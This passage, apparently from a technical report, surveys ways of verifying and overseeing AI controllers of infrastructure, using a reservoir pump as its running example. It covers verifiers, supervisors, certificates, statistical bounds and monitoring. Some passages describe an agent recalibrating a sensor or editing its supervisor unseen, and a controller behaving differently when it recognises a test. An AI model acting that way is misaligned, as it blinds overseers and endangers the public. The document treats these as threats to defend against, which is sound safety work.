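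A better method can avoid the split. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that encloses each neuron between straight lines, so that it keeps track of how the neurons depend on the same input. A ReLU's output is never less than 0.4 times the number that goes into it, so b is at least 0.4(h − 4.2). The sum is therefore at most

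0.4 + 0.6(h − 4) − 1.5 × 0.4(h − 4.2) = 0.52.

The terms in h cancel, so the pump rate is at least 1.38, which is the exact minimum. Any slope from 0 to 1 would give a valid bound, and the software searches for slopes that give a tight one. With hundreds of neurons, the bound is usually still somewhat loose, and the verifier goes back to splitting. Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and a cautious modeller keeps the arrow if the result is "unknown".

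### What current tools can handle

Checking a network by itself is fairly quick. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the verifier Li and colleagues describe took about 7 seconds on many of the problems in one benchmark. Following a network and a plant together over many steps is harder, because the bounds from each step become the input to the next and any looseness in them accumulates.

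In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools, including their own, CLIPPER, on 12 such problems from a 2025 competition. The table gives the fastest proof by any of the six tools for some of these problems.

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds (CLIPPER) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 2.4 seconds (CROWN-Reach) |
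| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 13.3 seconds (CORA) |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 265.1 seconds (CORA) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | none |

The number of variables is a poor predictor of a problem's difficulty. CLIPPER proved the required property in six of the eight problems where the property holds. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while an older tool took four and a half hours. But Akinwande and colleagues say no leading solver can yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems. They also replaced each continuous plant with one that moves in fixed steps, so a proof doesn't cover what happens between steps.

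Shen and Chou (2026) report results for much larger systems in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Their tool took 0.2 seconds to bound the motion of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over two seconds of flight. The bounds on the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled flights. They also tested the tool on a network with three layers of 96 neurons, which is tiny by the standards of current AI.

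The 72-variable result covers one small box of starting states, with positions and velocities known to within 0.05. A region model has to cover every state, and cutting the range of each of the 72 variables in two would produce about 5 × 10²¹ boxes. Long runs also cause problems. When Shen and Chou extended their single-quadrotor runs to as much as five times the original length, the bounds became infinite for 42 per cent of trajectories under a neural controller, and splitting reduced this only to 24 per cent.

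The boundary test has an advantage here because it checks only which way the level moves at 4 m at a single instant. No slack builds up, and the result holds for as long as the assumptions do. However, the network has to behave well at every state on the boundary, including states the plant would never reach.

### One action per region

The engineer can avoid bounding the network by making it give the same output throughout each region. With the reservoir's seven bands, a controller could pump at 2.0 metres per hour in Empty-risk and Low, 1.2 from 4 to 5 m, 0.75 from 5 to 7 m, and not at all above 7 m. A person can read the whole controller as a list of seven numbers. But this controller is crude. When demand is 0.9 metres per hour, the level falls just above 5 m and rises just below it, so the pump keeps switching between two rates.

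An early test of this idea on a trained network used ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Its designers computed the advice as a huge table, and a later prototype compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Researchers had proved many properties of these networks in isolation, such as that one outputs a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. These proofs don't show that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how they move and on later advice.

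Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added a rounding step before the ACAS Xu networks. It rounded positions to the nearest cell of a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. Every state in a cell then produced the same advice, so running the network once per cell was enough to find its advice for the whole cell.

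They worked backwards from collisions, dividing the states in which the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there, and repeated the step. If no earlier states remained, the piece was unreachable. If the search reached states with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a route from a normal start to a collision.

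The search usually found a collision in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft collided again. In one case the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in. They had assumed perfect sensors, an instant response to commands and an intruder that flew straight, so sensor errors, delays and turns by the intruder could not have caused the collisions.

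Random testing would have missed the most surprising cases. The prototype's earlier evaluation used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for aircraft whose altitudes were converging, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. The fastest drone in those collisions was flying at 343 feet per second, while their backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

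Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe only for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof doesn't apply to the networks without rounding, so an operator would have to install the rounding step too. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

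Rounding works with a network of any size or design because the method only runs the network. An earlier study took 227 processor-hours to bound the smaller networks of a simpler collision-avoidance system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran needed about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. But rounding scales badly with the number of inputs, because each further input multiplies the number of cells, and a grid controller may have thousands of inputs.

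### Repairing the cells that fail

Bak and Tran could show which encounters went wrong, but they could only suggest fixes such as retraining the networks to act at longer range. Retraining alters the controller everywhere and may cause new failures. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) build the rounding into the controller from the start, so that each cell has one action, and then change the actions only in cells where the proof fails.

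The controllers learn by the usual gradient methods but are exactly equivalent to digital circuits made of small lookup tables. The repair method is called ReachECO.

1. **Move forward.** From the permitted starting states, the software computes every state the plant might be in after the next step, erring on the large side.
2. **Look for another action.** If some of those states might be unsafe, it searches for a different action in the cell that led there.
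3. **Go back if necessary.** A car may already be too close to brake in time. If no action works, the software returns to the step before and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. It can also record states from which no action helps, so as not to search them again.
4. **Reconcile the repairs.** Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller.
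5. **Continue from the earliest change.** The software stops when a further step adds no new states, which proves safety for ever, or when it reaches a set number of steps. Otherwise it may report that it does not know.

In adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the one ahead, the method repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained, and then proved them safe for any length of time. This took about 2 seconds when the software was given the states in which a collision was unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it was given only the definition of a collision and tried full braking. Given the unavoidable-collision states, the method changed the action in about 8 per cent of cells, whereas retraining the same kind of controller until it passed changed 97 per cent. The repaired controllers also scored higher on the measure used to train them, averaging 3,861 compared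 with 2,434 before repair.

A competing patching method changed only 1.2 per cent of an ordinary network's behaviour. But that network was safer to begin with, and the verifier could not handle the patched version, so nobody has proved it safe.

The method also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, a task from the same competition as the docking problem on which all six tools in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison failed. The two results are not directly comparable, because Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers and chose a type that would be easy to verify. In the worst of the three, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, so the controller has more than 330 million cells, too many for anyone to read as regions.

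However, the list of changes may be short enough to read. In a third test, a car controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated drives, but the proof failed after three steps. The method fixed this in 42 seconds by changing the action in 39 cells, and an engineer could check whether each new action makes sense. The simulated drives rarely reached some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether a rare failure was possible there or the bounds were too cautious, but the changes were enough for the proof in either case.

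All three tasks have few variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important future challenge. A water company could realistically assign one action to each region in a model of a single pumping station, but not in a model of its whole network.

### A supervisor that overrules the controller

A supervisor makes it unnecessary to analyse the AI controller. For the reservoir, the supervisor could be two lines of code between the network and the pump. When the water level is below 5 m, the program raises any request for less than 1.2 metres per hour to 1.2. When the level is above 7 m, it replaces every request with zero. For example, if the network's request is 0.7 at a level of 4.3 m, the pump runs at 1.2. The four-arrow diagram is then sound for any network the company installs, and the engineer needs to verify only the two lines.

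*Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to plants with random disturbances. A safety advisor computes the action most likely to keep the plant within its safety requirement. At every step, a supervisor checks the AI controller's request against rules derived from the same requirement and uses the advisor's action if the request breaks them. The requirement can cover the order of events as well as single states, for example that a pump must not restart before an inspection. The guarantee is a probability that allows for error in the finite model used in the design.

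A supervisor has to be strict enough to be safe but not so strict that the AI controller is pointless. An older design, Simplex, switches from the better controller to a simple, proven one at the edge of a region from which the simple one can recover. Zhong and colleagues say this region is usually very conservative, so Simplex stops using the better controller more than necessary. In the reservoir, the network is completely free only between 5 and 7 m. If filling the reservoir to 7.8 m at night could save a lot of electricity, the two-line supervisor would prevent it, although 7.8 m is still Normal.

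The supervisor is also hard to scale. Zhong and colleagues build the advisor from a finite model, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. To reduce it, they first simplify the plant model, which adds another approximation that the guarantee must account for.

A good supervisor can also hide a bad controller. The water stays in Normal whether the network outputs sensible rates or outputs rates every hour that would drain the reservoir, and an overseer who watches only the regions can't tell the difference. This matters because the supervisor may fail, or somebody may switch it off for maintenance. The diagram should therefore record each action the supervisor replaces as an event. If the supervisor replaced two actions last month and two hundred this month, somebody should find out why before relying on it further.

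### Proof without regions

All these approaches divide the states into cells at some point, and the number of cells limits them. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who helped develop finite abstractions and co-wrote the repair study, recommends such abstractions only where they are appropriate. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), he writes that the best algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. He prefers certificates, which are functions that assign each state a number and obey rules that together imply the property.

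The trolley from Matni and Oishi's work shows how much a certificate can achieve. For a trolley that moves at speed v towards the limit at 5 and brakes at a rate of 3, the certificate is the number

C = position + v²/6.

As the trolley brakes, its position increases at the rate v and the other term decreases at the rate v, so C does not change. When the trolley stops, C equals its position, so a trolley that starts with C below 5 stops before the limit. This one line of algebra covers infinitely many states and follows the curved boundary exactly, which no grid of boxes can do. Ten independent trolleys would need ten such lines, whereas the number of boxes for all ten together would be the product of the numbers for each trolley.

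When nobody can guess the formula, a computer can search for one. Abate's method trains a neural network on sampled states until it appears to satisfy the rules, then uses a solver to look for any state, sampled or not, that breaks them. Engineers can train the controller and its certificate together. Certificates also work for plants that behave randomly. Suppose the certificate's number is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than the starting number, so a plant whose number starts at 0.01 has at most a 1 per cent chance. Calculating this bound doesn't require a range of probabilities for each region.

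Ammann's thesis for ARIA suggests a similar approach, which seems better for proving a single property of a plant with many variables.

Checking the certificate still involves a finite partition of the states. Li and colleagues show how to verify a certificate that proves a plant settles at a target. The certificate assigns each state a number, which must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Their verifier bounds the change in that number over a box of states, and splits the box whenever the bound is too loose. The boxes are used only for this check, so nobody has to label them or join them with arrows, but adding variables can still greatly increase their number.

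A failed search for a certificate is also less informative than a failed search in a region model. If no certificate turns up, the plant may be unsafe, or the training may have missed a valid one. A failed search in a region model ends with a path that an engineer can try to follow in the simulator.

An engineer can read the trolley's formula and see why it works, but can't do the same with a certificate made of several hundred neurons. A person can still usefully check the starting states, the states to avoid, and the equations and disturbances that the proof assumes, all of which a region model also needs. But the overseer learns only that the property holds. A certificate that the reservoir never overflows does not show whether the water is usually at 5 m or 8.9 m, or what is likely to happen next. Each new question may need a new certificate, while an overseer can use the same diagram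 to answer many questions.

Certificates and labelled regions work well together. For the reservoir under the two rules, take C = (h − 6)², which equals 4 at both edges of Normal and is lower in between. Its rate of change is 2(h − 6)(u − d). At 4 m this is at most −0.8, because the water is rising by at least 0.2 metres an hour. At 8 m it is at most −2, because the water is falling by at least 0.5 metres an hour. So C can't rise above 4 and a water level in Normal stays there, which proves that no arrow leaves Normal. For a larger plant, software could keep a certificate for each missing arrow and show the overseer only the labelled boxes.

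### Agents that act outside the model

All these proofs assume that the controller's only output is a number with a known effect on the plant, such as a pump rate. A general-purpose AI agent, typically a language model that works through software, can also write files, run commands and send messages. With a login to the water company's systems, it could change the pump rate, but also recalibrate a sensor, mute an alarm, edit the supervisor's two lines of code or email a contractor to close a valve. The reservoir's simulator has variables for the water level, pump rate and demand, but none for these other actions.

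Suppose the agent recalibrates the level sensor and leaves it reading 2.5 m too low. The supervisor stops the pump when the sensor reads 7 m, but by then the water may be at 9.5 m and spilling over the wall. The overseer's display still shows Normal, and every proof about the four-arrow diagram remains correct for the simulator.

More computing power does not help a check find an action that the model leaves out. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that engineers build formal requirements from basic statements that are true or false in each state of the model. Engineers therefore cannot check the requirement "never recalibrate a sensor without permission" unless the model includes sensor calibration.

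The most reliable remedy is to remove the extra actions. In Zhong and colleagues' design, the untrusted controller can reach the plant only through a tightly monitored interface. An agent that can only submit a pump rate can be modelled like any other controller, however capable it is. The company loses much of the reason for using a general-purpose agent, but the restriction may be worthwhile for a pump.

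If the agent needs wider access, the modeller can add a variable for each thing the agent may change, such as whether the sensor's calibration is still the approved one. Ten yes-or-no variables would turn the reservoir's five regions into 5,120. A simpler option is to add a single region labelled "controller has acted outside the model". Any change to a file, setting or account that is not on an approved list would move the plant into this region, and only a person could move it out. The overseer would learn from this label that the other labels were no longer proven correct, but not what the agent had done. This option would also depend on a log that the agent cannot edit.

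## Checking the model against the simulator and the plant

A region model can go wrong without anyone tampering with the plant. Suppose the reservoir's pump has worn and delivers only three-quarters of the rate the controller requests. At 4 m the two rules allow a request of 1.2 metres per hour, so the pump may deliver only 0.9. If the town is using 1.0, the water falls into Low, which the four-arrow diagram rules out. The proof that the diagram matches the simulator still holds, but the simulator no longer matches the plant.

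These two gaps require different evidence. An engineer can check the diagram against the simulator by proving soundness from the equations or by running the simulator as many times as computing power permits. Checking the simulator against the plant requires measurements, which arrive slowly.

### Learning the events from runs

A water company may have bought a simulator whose code it can run but not read. The engineer can then run it from many starting conditions, record the water's region at each moment, and draw an arrow for every crossing between regions. Unlike a diagram calculated from equations, this one can miss a possible crossing, which is the dangerous kind of error, because it shows only crossings that occurred in some run.

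Software can also learn where to put the boundaries. In *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, Faghihi (2026) built finite diagrams from runs of a simulated aircraft autopilot with seven inputs. Faghihi used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to find the input values that best separated runs that met a requirement from runs that failed it. Those values became the boundaries between ranges such as low, medium and high. The learned diagrams had on average 11.6 per cent fewer states and transitions than diagrams whose variables and ranges a person had chosen, and their accuracy was 18.5 per cent better. These figures do not establish soundness, because an accurate diagram can still lack a rare event.

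Faghihi also separates requirements that pass vacuously, meaning that the situation they concern never arises in the diagram, from other requirements that pass. For example, "After every overflow, the pump stops" is true of any diagram without an overflow, even if the overflow is missing only because no run happened to produce one.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the engineer finishes the diagram and then makes 3,000 fresh runs. Each is a simulated day with an independently drawn starting level and pattern of demand. None contains a missing event, meaning a crossing for which the diagram has no arrow. If a fraction p of all such runs contained one, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives

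p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998.

At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such runs contain a missing event. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A rate just under 0.1 per cent would still mean a missing event about once every 1,000 days, or once every 100 days across ten similar reservoirs.

The check has to use new runs. The engineer turned every crossing in the original runs into an arrow, so those runs cannot reveal an event that is missing from the diagram.

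Coppola (2026), in *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees*, avoids this restriction with a bound that lets the same runs be used to build and judge the model. Each state of the model is a short sequence of labels, such as "Normal, Normal, Low", and one sequence can follow another if they overlap like dominoes. The software then finds the smallest number of runs that together contain every sequence found. If 3 runs out of 10,000 contain them all, the next run is unlikely to contain a new one, but if almost every run added a sequence, there are probably many more that haven't yet appeared. Scenario theory, a branch of statistics, turns this count into the bound.

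The method needs no equations and no measurements of the exact state. It assumes a deterministic system, runs of a fixed length, and starting states drawn independently from one distribution. Coppola first tried it on a two-variable system that settles to a fixed point. In that test, the bound had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong.

| Regions | Labels per sequence | Runs | Bound on runs with unmodelled behaviour | Rate found in testing |
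|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 3 | 100,000 | 0.35% | 0.0006% |
| Much finer grid | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| Much finer grid | 9 | 1,000,000 | 6.9% | 0.52% |

The bounds are conservative, by a factor of almost 600 in the first row. They were looser on the finer grid, despite ten times as many runs, because more regions produce more sequences to discover. This is a reason to use a few coarse labels, apart from their being easier for people to read.

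The method needed far less data with only three labels. Coppola trained a controller by trial and error to steer round obstacles to a target, and labelled each position as target, obstacle or free space. The software found 27 sequences in 10,000 runs of 40 steps, and three runs contained all of them. Every path in the resulting model reached the target safely, so at least 99.6 per cent of runs from random starting points should do the same.

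The length of the runs matters as much as their number. Coppola describes a quantity between 0 and 1 that halves at each step until it reaches a small threshold, then jumps back to at least one half. If the threshold is 0.0001, an engineer who tests 3,000 single steps from random starting values has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing the jump. The engineer could then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1 per cent of single steps contain a jump, yet every run makes one within 15 steps. An engineer therefore cannot apply a bound from short runs to longer ones without knowing something more about the system, for example that differences between starting states shrink over time, which is not true of the reservoir's water level.

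### When the controller changes which runs occur

The 0.1 per cent figure applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the 3,000. A new controller can make different runs common.

Suppose the simulator includes a circuit breaker that shuts the pump down for four hours if it restarts too often. Under the old controller this happens in one run in 5,000, so 3,000 runs have a 55 per cent chance of missing it. The company then installs an AI controller that switches the pump on and off every few minutes to follow the electricity price. If the breaker trips at 5.5 m, the water falls by 2 to 4 metres, into Low or Empty-risk, before the pump comes back. The old runs correctly suggested that trips were very rare under the old controller, but the breaker now trips most days.

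A controller trained in the simulator makes this worse, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that rarely appears in random runs.

Coppola's remedy assumes the worst about the controller's choices. In one test system, the controller picked one of three inputs at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible sequences. For randomly chosen inputs, at most 0.0151 per cent of runs would fall outside the model. But some starting states might lead to such a run under only one of the 81 sequences, and a controller could pick that sequence every time. Coppola therefore multiplies the bound by 81, which gives 1.23 per cent. For the reservoir, three pump settings chosen hourly for a day give about 282 billion sequences, and multiplying even a one-in-a-billion bound by that number leaves no guarantee.

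The alternative is to fix the controller first, put it inside the simulator and sample the two together. Coppola compared the approaches on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, using a million runs for each. The bound on unmodelled behaviour was 2.4 per cent when the controller was designed from the learned model and 1.4 per cent when it was trained first and then sampled. The car also reached the top about 39 steps sooner on average with the controller trained first. The two models used different regions, so the comparison is not quite fair.

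For infrastructure, the only practical choice is usually to fix the controller's design before the runs and do new runs after every change. Each new set of runs should also use new starting conditions, because a developer who adjusts the controller until it passes the same 3,000 conditions is using them as training data.

### Compressing the state before dividing it

A plant with dozens of variables has too many regions to handle with either equations or runs. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, train a neural network to compress the full state into two numbers and build the regions in that two-dimensional "latent" space. Many full states then share one point, and they may move to different points at the next step. The software therefore learns bounds on the set of points they can reach, and draws an arrow to every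 region that set touches.

If every path from a latent region is safe and reaches the goal, then every run from a full state that maps into that region is also safe and reaches the goal, with confidence of at least 99.99 per cent. The method learns from one-step samples, as a test of single steps does, but it also assumes a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour varies between neighbouring states, which lets the software cover the states between the samples. It further assumes independent samples without noise, a fully measured state, and enough data to learn an accurate model. The compressing network must have a restricted, convex form so that the software can work out where the goal and the unsafe regions lie after compression.

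| Test system | Share of latent space verified | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | over 99.99% | 8 minutes |
| 6 variables | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 variables with an obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| Robot with 26 variables | 48% | 104 minutes |

Compression helped on the six-variable system without the obstacle. An uncompressed coarse grid over all six variables took 51 minutes and verified only the states already in the goal.

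The 26-variable result is less impressive than it sounds, because two numbers are enough to describe the robot's state. The robot moves on a flat floor, and its state consists of two coordinates and 24 distance readings. With the obstacles fixed, the position determines all 24 readings. Reed and colleagues note that the latent space resembles a flipped and rescaled map of the room. A transmission grid has many flows that vary separately, so reducing its state to two numbers might merge dangerous states with safe ones. The method would then still be sound but would verify very little.

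An overseer would also struggle to name a region of a latent space learned by a network. In the three-variable test, Reed and colleagues required one latent coordinate to equal one of the original variables. A water company could similarly require one coordinate to equal the level of its most important reservoir.

### Searching for near misses

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare events. A falsifier is a program that searches for a run that breaks a requirement, guided by how close each earlier run came to breaking it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual measure of this closeness, the robustness degree. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run breaks it, and its size is the margin. If the reservoir level must stay between 2 and 9 m, a run whose level comes closest to a limit at 2.3 m scores 0.3,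 and a run whose level drops to 1.8 m scores −0.2.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a falsifier that trains a decision tree on these scores. The falsifier picks the group of runs that the tree predicts will break the requirement, or the group closest to breaking it if there is none. It simulates more runs under that group's conditions, adds them to the data and retrains the tree. An engineer can use the results to add missing arrows, but these runs do not count towards the 3,000 because the falsifier chose them instead of drawing them at random.

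The scores can also define the regions. A plant with hundreds of variables and three requirements would then need only three numbers, each a margin to one requirement. The margins have to stay separate, because if the reservoir's diagram recorded only the smallest one, 3 m and 8 m would share a region. Both are 1 m from a limit, but one level needs more pumping and the other needs none. Even separate margins omit information that affects what happens next. Water at 6 m has the same margins whether the pump is working or broken, so a diagram built this way needs its own evidence that no event is missing.

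### Comparing the simulator with the plant

Conformance testing means giving the simulator and the plant the same inputs and comparing what they do. Suppose the controller requests 1.2 metres per hour and the town uses 0.8. The simulator predicts that the level will rise by 0.4 metres in an hour, but in the plant, with its worn pump, it rises by only 0.1 metres. A decent gauge would show the difference, but both levels may be labelled Normal. Engineers should therefore compare levels and rates as well as regions.

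They also need to know how large a mismatch the proof can tolerate. In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and Garlan (2023) search in simulation for small deviations in the system that make a controller break its requirement. For the reservoir at 4 m, the pump must deliver more than 1.0 metre per hour when the controller requests 1.2. The four-arrow diagram therefore holds until the pump has lost about 17 per cent of its output, a loss that a maintenance crew can measure.

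A failed conformance test usually records a mismatch without explaining it. *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces* (Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, 2020) proposes learning a new model from field data and comparing it with the certified one. Its example is an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically in three modes. A patient's response to insulin changes with meals, exercise and mental state, and designers cannot reproduce all of these changes beforehand. The learning software divides the recordings into modes, fits equations to each mode and works out what triggers each switch. If the modes, equations or triggers differ from those in the certified model, the engineer repeats the safety analysis on the learned one. Using data from an outpatient study, Lamrani and colleagues found a scenario with a clear safety violation.

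This approach both detects and locates the change, but it assumes that the recordings are noiseless and that the manufacturer supplies the reference model. Lamrani and colleagues also point to Volkswagen's defeat device, which let cars pass official emission tests without properly meeting the standards. A controller that can recognise a test could likewise behave differently during it, so some recordings should come from ordinary operation.

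Replaying past incidents tests the simulator under stress, which ordinary operation rarely does. The engineer should replay each incident twice. In the first replay, the simulator receives the recorded weather, demand, equipment failures and control actions, and should produce the recorded events at about the recorded times. If the water entered Low at 3 a.m. but stays in Normal in the simulation, the simulator leaves something out. A match proves little if the developers tuned the simulator to reproduce that incident. In the second replay, the AI controller chooses the actions. Once its actions differ from the operators', the recording no longer shows how the plant would have responded, so the rest of the replay depends on the simulator's accuracy.

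### Watching for impossible events

Once the plant is running, software can compare each crossing with the diagram and raise an alarm if there is no arrow for it. Under the two rules, a single fall from Normal to Low means that something is wrong with the pump, the gauge, the demand assumption, the controller or the diagram, but the alarm does not identify which. The software also needs some tolerance for measurement error near a boundary, or a ripple at 4 m will set off the alarm.

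Keeping doubtful arrows in the diagram makes the proof more cautious, but any that are spurious make this kind of monitoring less sensitive. With the reservoir's eight-arrow diagram, for example, the worn pump would never trigger an alarm.

An alarm at the boundary may also come late. With the worn pump and peak demand, a water level just below 5 m falls 0.1 metres an hour and takes about ten hours to reach 4 m. The proof assumes that the level in this band rises by at least 0.2 metres an hour. Software that checked this assumption directly could raise an alarm within the first hour, about nine hours before the water reaches 4 m, which the model rules out. The monitor should therefore check the range of demand, the pump's actual output and the direction of flow as well as the labels.

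*Mosaic* (2023) describes a monitor that forecasts safety risk using a Markov decision process learned from 20,000 randomly sampled simulator runs. Every five seconds of a simulation, the monitor finds the system's current state in that model and computes the risk from there. This could give a warning before any assumption fails. However, the forecast depends on the simulator, so it may be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate, which is a problem that a check for impossible events would reveal.

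### What an update undoes

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Pump repaired or replaced | Measure its output and delay, correct the simulator, repeat the calculation at every boundary and recompute how early the warnings must start |
| New factory connected to the supply | Revise the range of demand, then repeat the same calculations |
| Level gauge replaced | Check its calibration and reset the monitor's tolerance |
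| New AI controller behind the same verified supervisor | Keep the proven arrows, but repeat every estimate that came from runs |
| New AI controller without a supervisor | Repeat the proof about the network, and every estimate that came from runs |
| Simulator software updated | Repeat the conformance tests and replays, and rebuild any diagram learned from runs |

A verified supervisor therefore saves the most work. Without one, frequent updates are still feasible in simulation. If each simulated day takes a minute, 3,000 runs take 50 hours on one processor, or less than an hour on a hundred. Evidence from the plant takes longer to collect because some conditions are seasonal. For example, nobody can measure how a new pump performs at peak summer demand until summer.

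### What an assessor should ask for

- The versions of the simulator, controller, supervisor and diagram that the developers checked, with evidence that the company installed the same ones.
- The assumed range of each input, delay and sensor error, and the date when somebody last measured it.
- For every arrow that the diagram lacks, whether a proof or only a set of runs rules the event out.
- For the runs, their number, length, starting conditions and controller, and whether the engineer made them after finishing the diagram.
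- The worst near miss that a falsifier found, and how much computing time it had.
- The largest mismatch between simulator and plant, in metres or megawatts, and the mismatch at which the proof fails.
- Replays of incidents that the developers did not use to tune the simulator.
- The log of impossible events, with an explanation of each one.
- A list of the changes that require new checks, and the name of the person who can keep the controller switched off until they are finished.

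### Legal duties

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe these as components whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt operations. An AI controller that could flood a road seems to qualify. However, a recital in the Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A company could therefore argue that its main pump controller is not a safety component, even if the supervisor that overrules the controller is one.

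The Act requires documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting for high-risk systems. Article 14 also requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that oversight can include built-in constraints that the AI system cannot override. The reservoir's supervisor is one such constraint. The EU has postponed these duties, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

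Two voluntary technical documents from 2024 are closer to engineering practice. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how people observe a system, take control from it and verify that they can.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries issued joint, non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical plant. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks, decide whether a plant needs AI at all, test models continually, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place. Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how many runs to do or how far the simulator may differ from the plant, so an assessor has to choose those figures and defend them.

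## Displaying regions and events to an overseer

Overseers can notice anomalies and override the controller, as Article 14 requires, only if their screen shows them what they need. The information they need depends on whether they are approving a plan, watching the plant live or reviewing what happened.

An overseer who approves a plan usually has time to study it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes tools that balance air traffic up to seven days ahead, leaving ample time to review their recommendations. Suppose the reservoir's AI controller proposes filling to 7.8 m overnight, when electricity is cheap, instead of stopping at 7 m. Both levels are Normal. But if the pump then sticks at full power, the water could reach 9 m in as little as 48 minutes from 7.8 m, compared with 80 minutes from 7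 m. The approval screen should therefore show both the plan and what could follow a failure, with the assumptions behind each.

During live operation, the overseer needs to see the current region, whether the level is rising or falling, and how much time is left before it reaches the next boundary. The screen should also show whether the AI controller, the supervisor program or a person is setting the pump rate, and which actions would work now.

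An investigator needs a record of when each event happened, along with the water levels, the controller's requests and the supervisor's replacements for them. The record should also include what was on the overseer's screen at each moment, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the overseer ignored a warning or never received it.

### Predicting the next region

A display that is accurate at every moment can still mislead people about what comes next. Oishi and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that crashed on a test flight in Toulouse in 1994, killing all seven people on board. The pilot was attempting a go-around with a simulated engine failure. The aircraft stalled after an unexpected combination of its dynamics, its protection software and confusing cockpit indications.

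Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose method Oishi and colleagues used on their landing display, set out a test for such faults in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The test compares two finite diagrams. One describes the machine, and the other is the simplified model that an operator forms from the display and the manual. Software starts both in matching states, applies every possible event to both, and repeats this for each new pair of states it reaches. The display fails if

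- the operator's model predicts one mode and the machine enters another,
- the machine has an available action that the operator's model lacks, or
- the operator's model includes an action that the machine does not have.

The operator's model may leave out anything that makes no difference to the task.

The simpler of the reservoir's controllers switches the pump at 5 and 7 m. An operator who sees "Low" would expect the water to recover, and it will if the pump is running. But after the fault that leaves the water at 3 m with the pump off, the next region is Empty-risk. The display fails because "Low" can lead to two different regions. A symbol beside the label showing whether the pump is on or off fixes this, and the operator still has only five names to learn.

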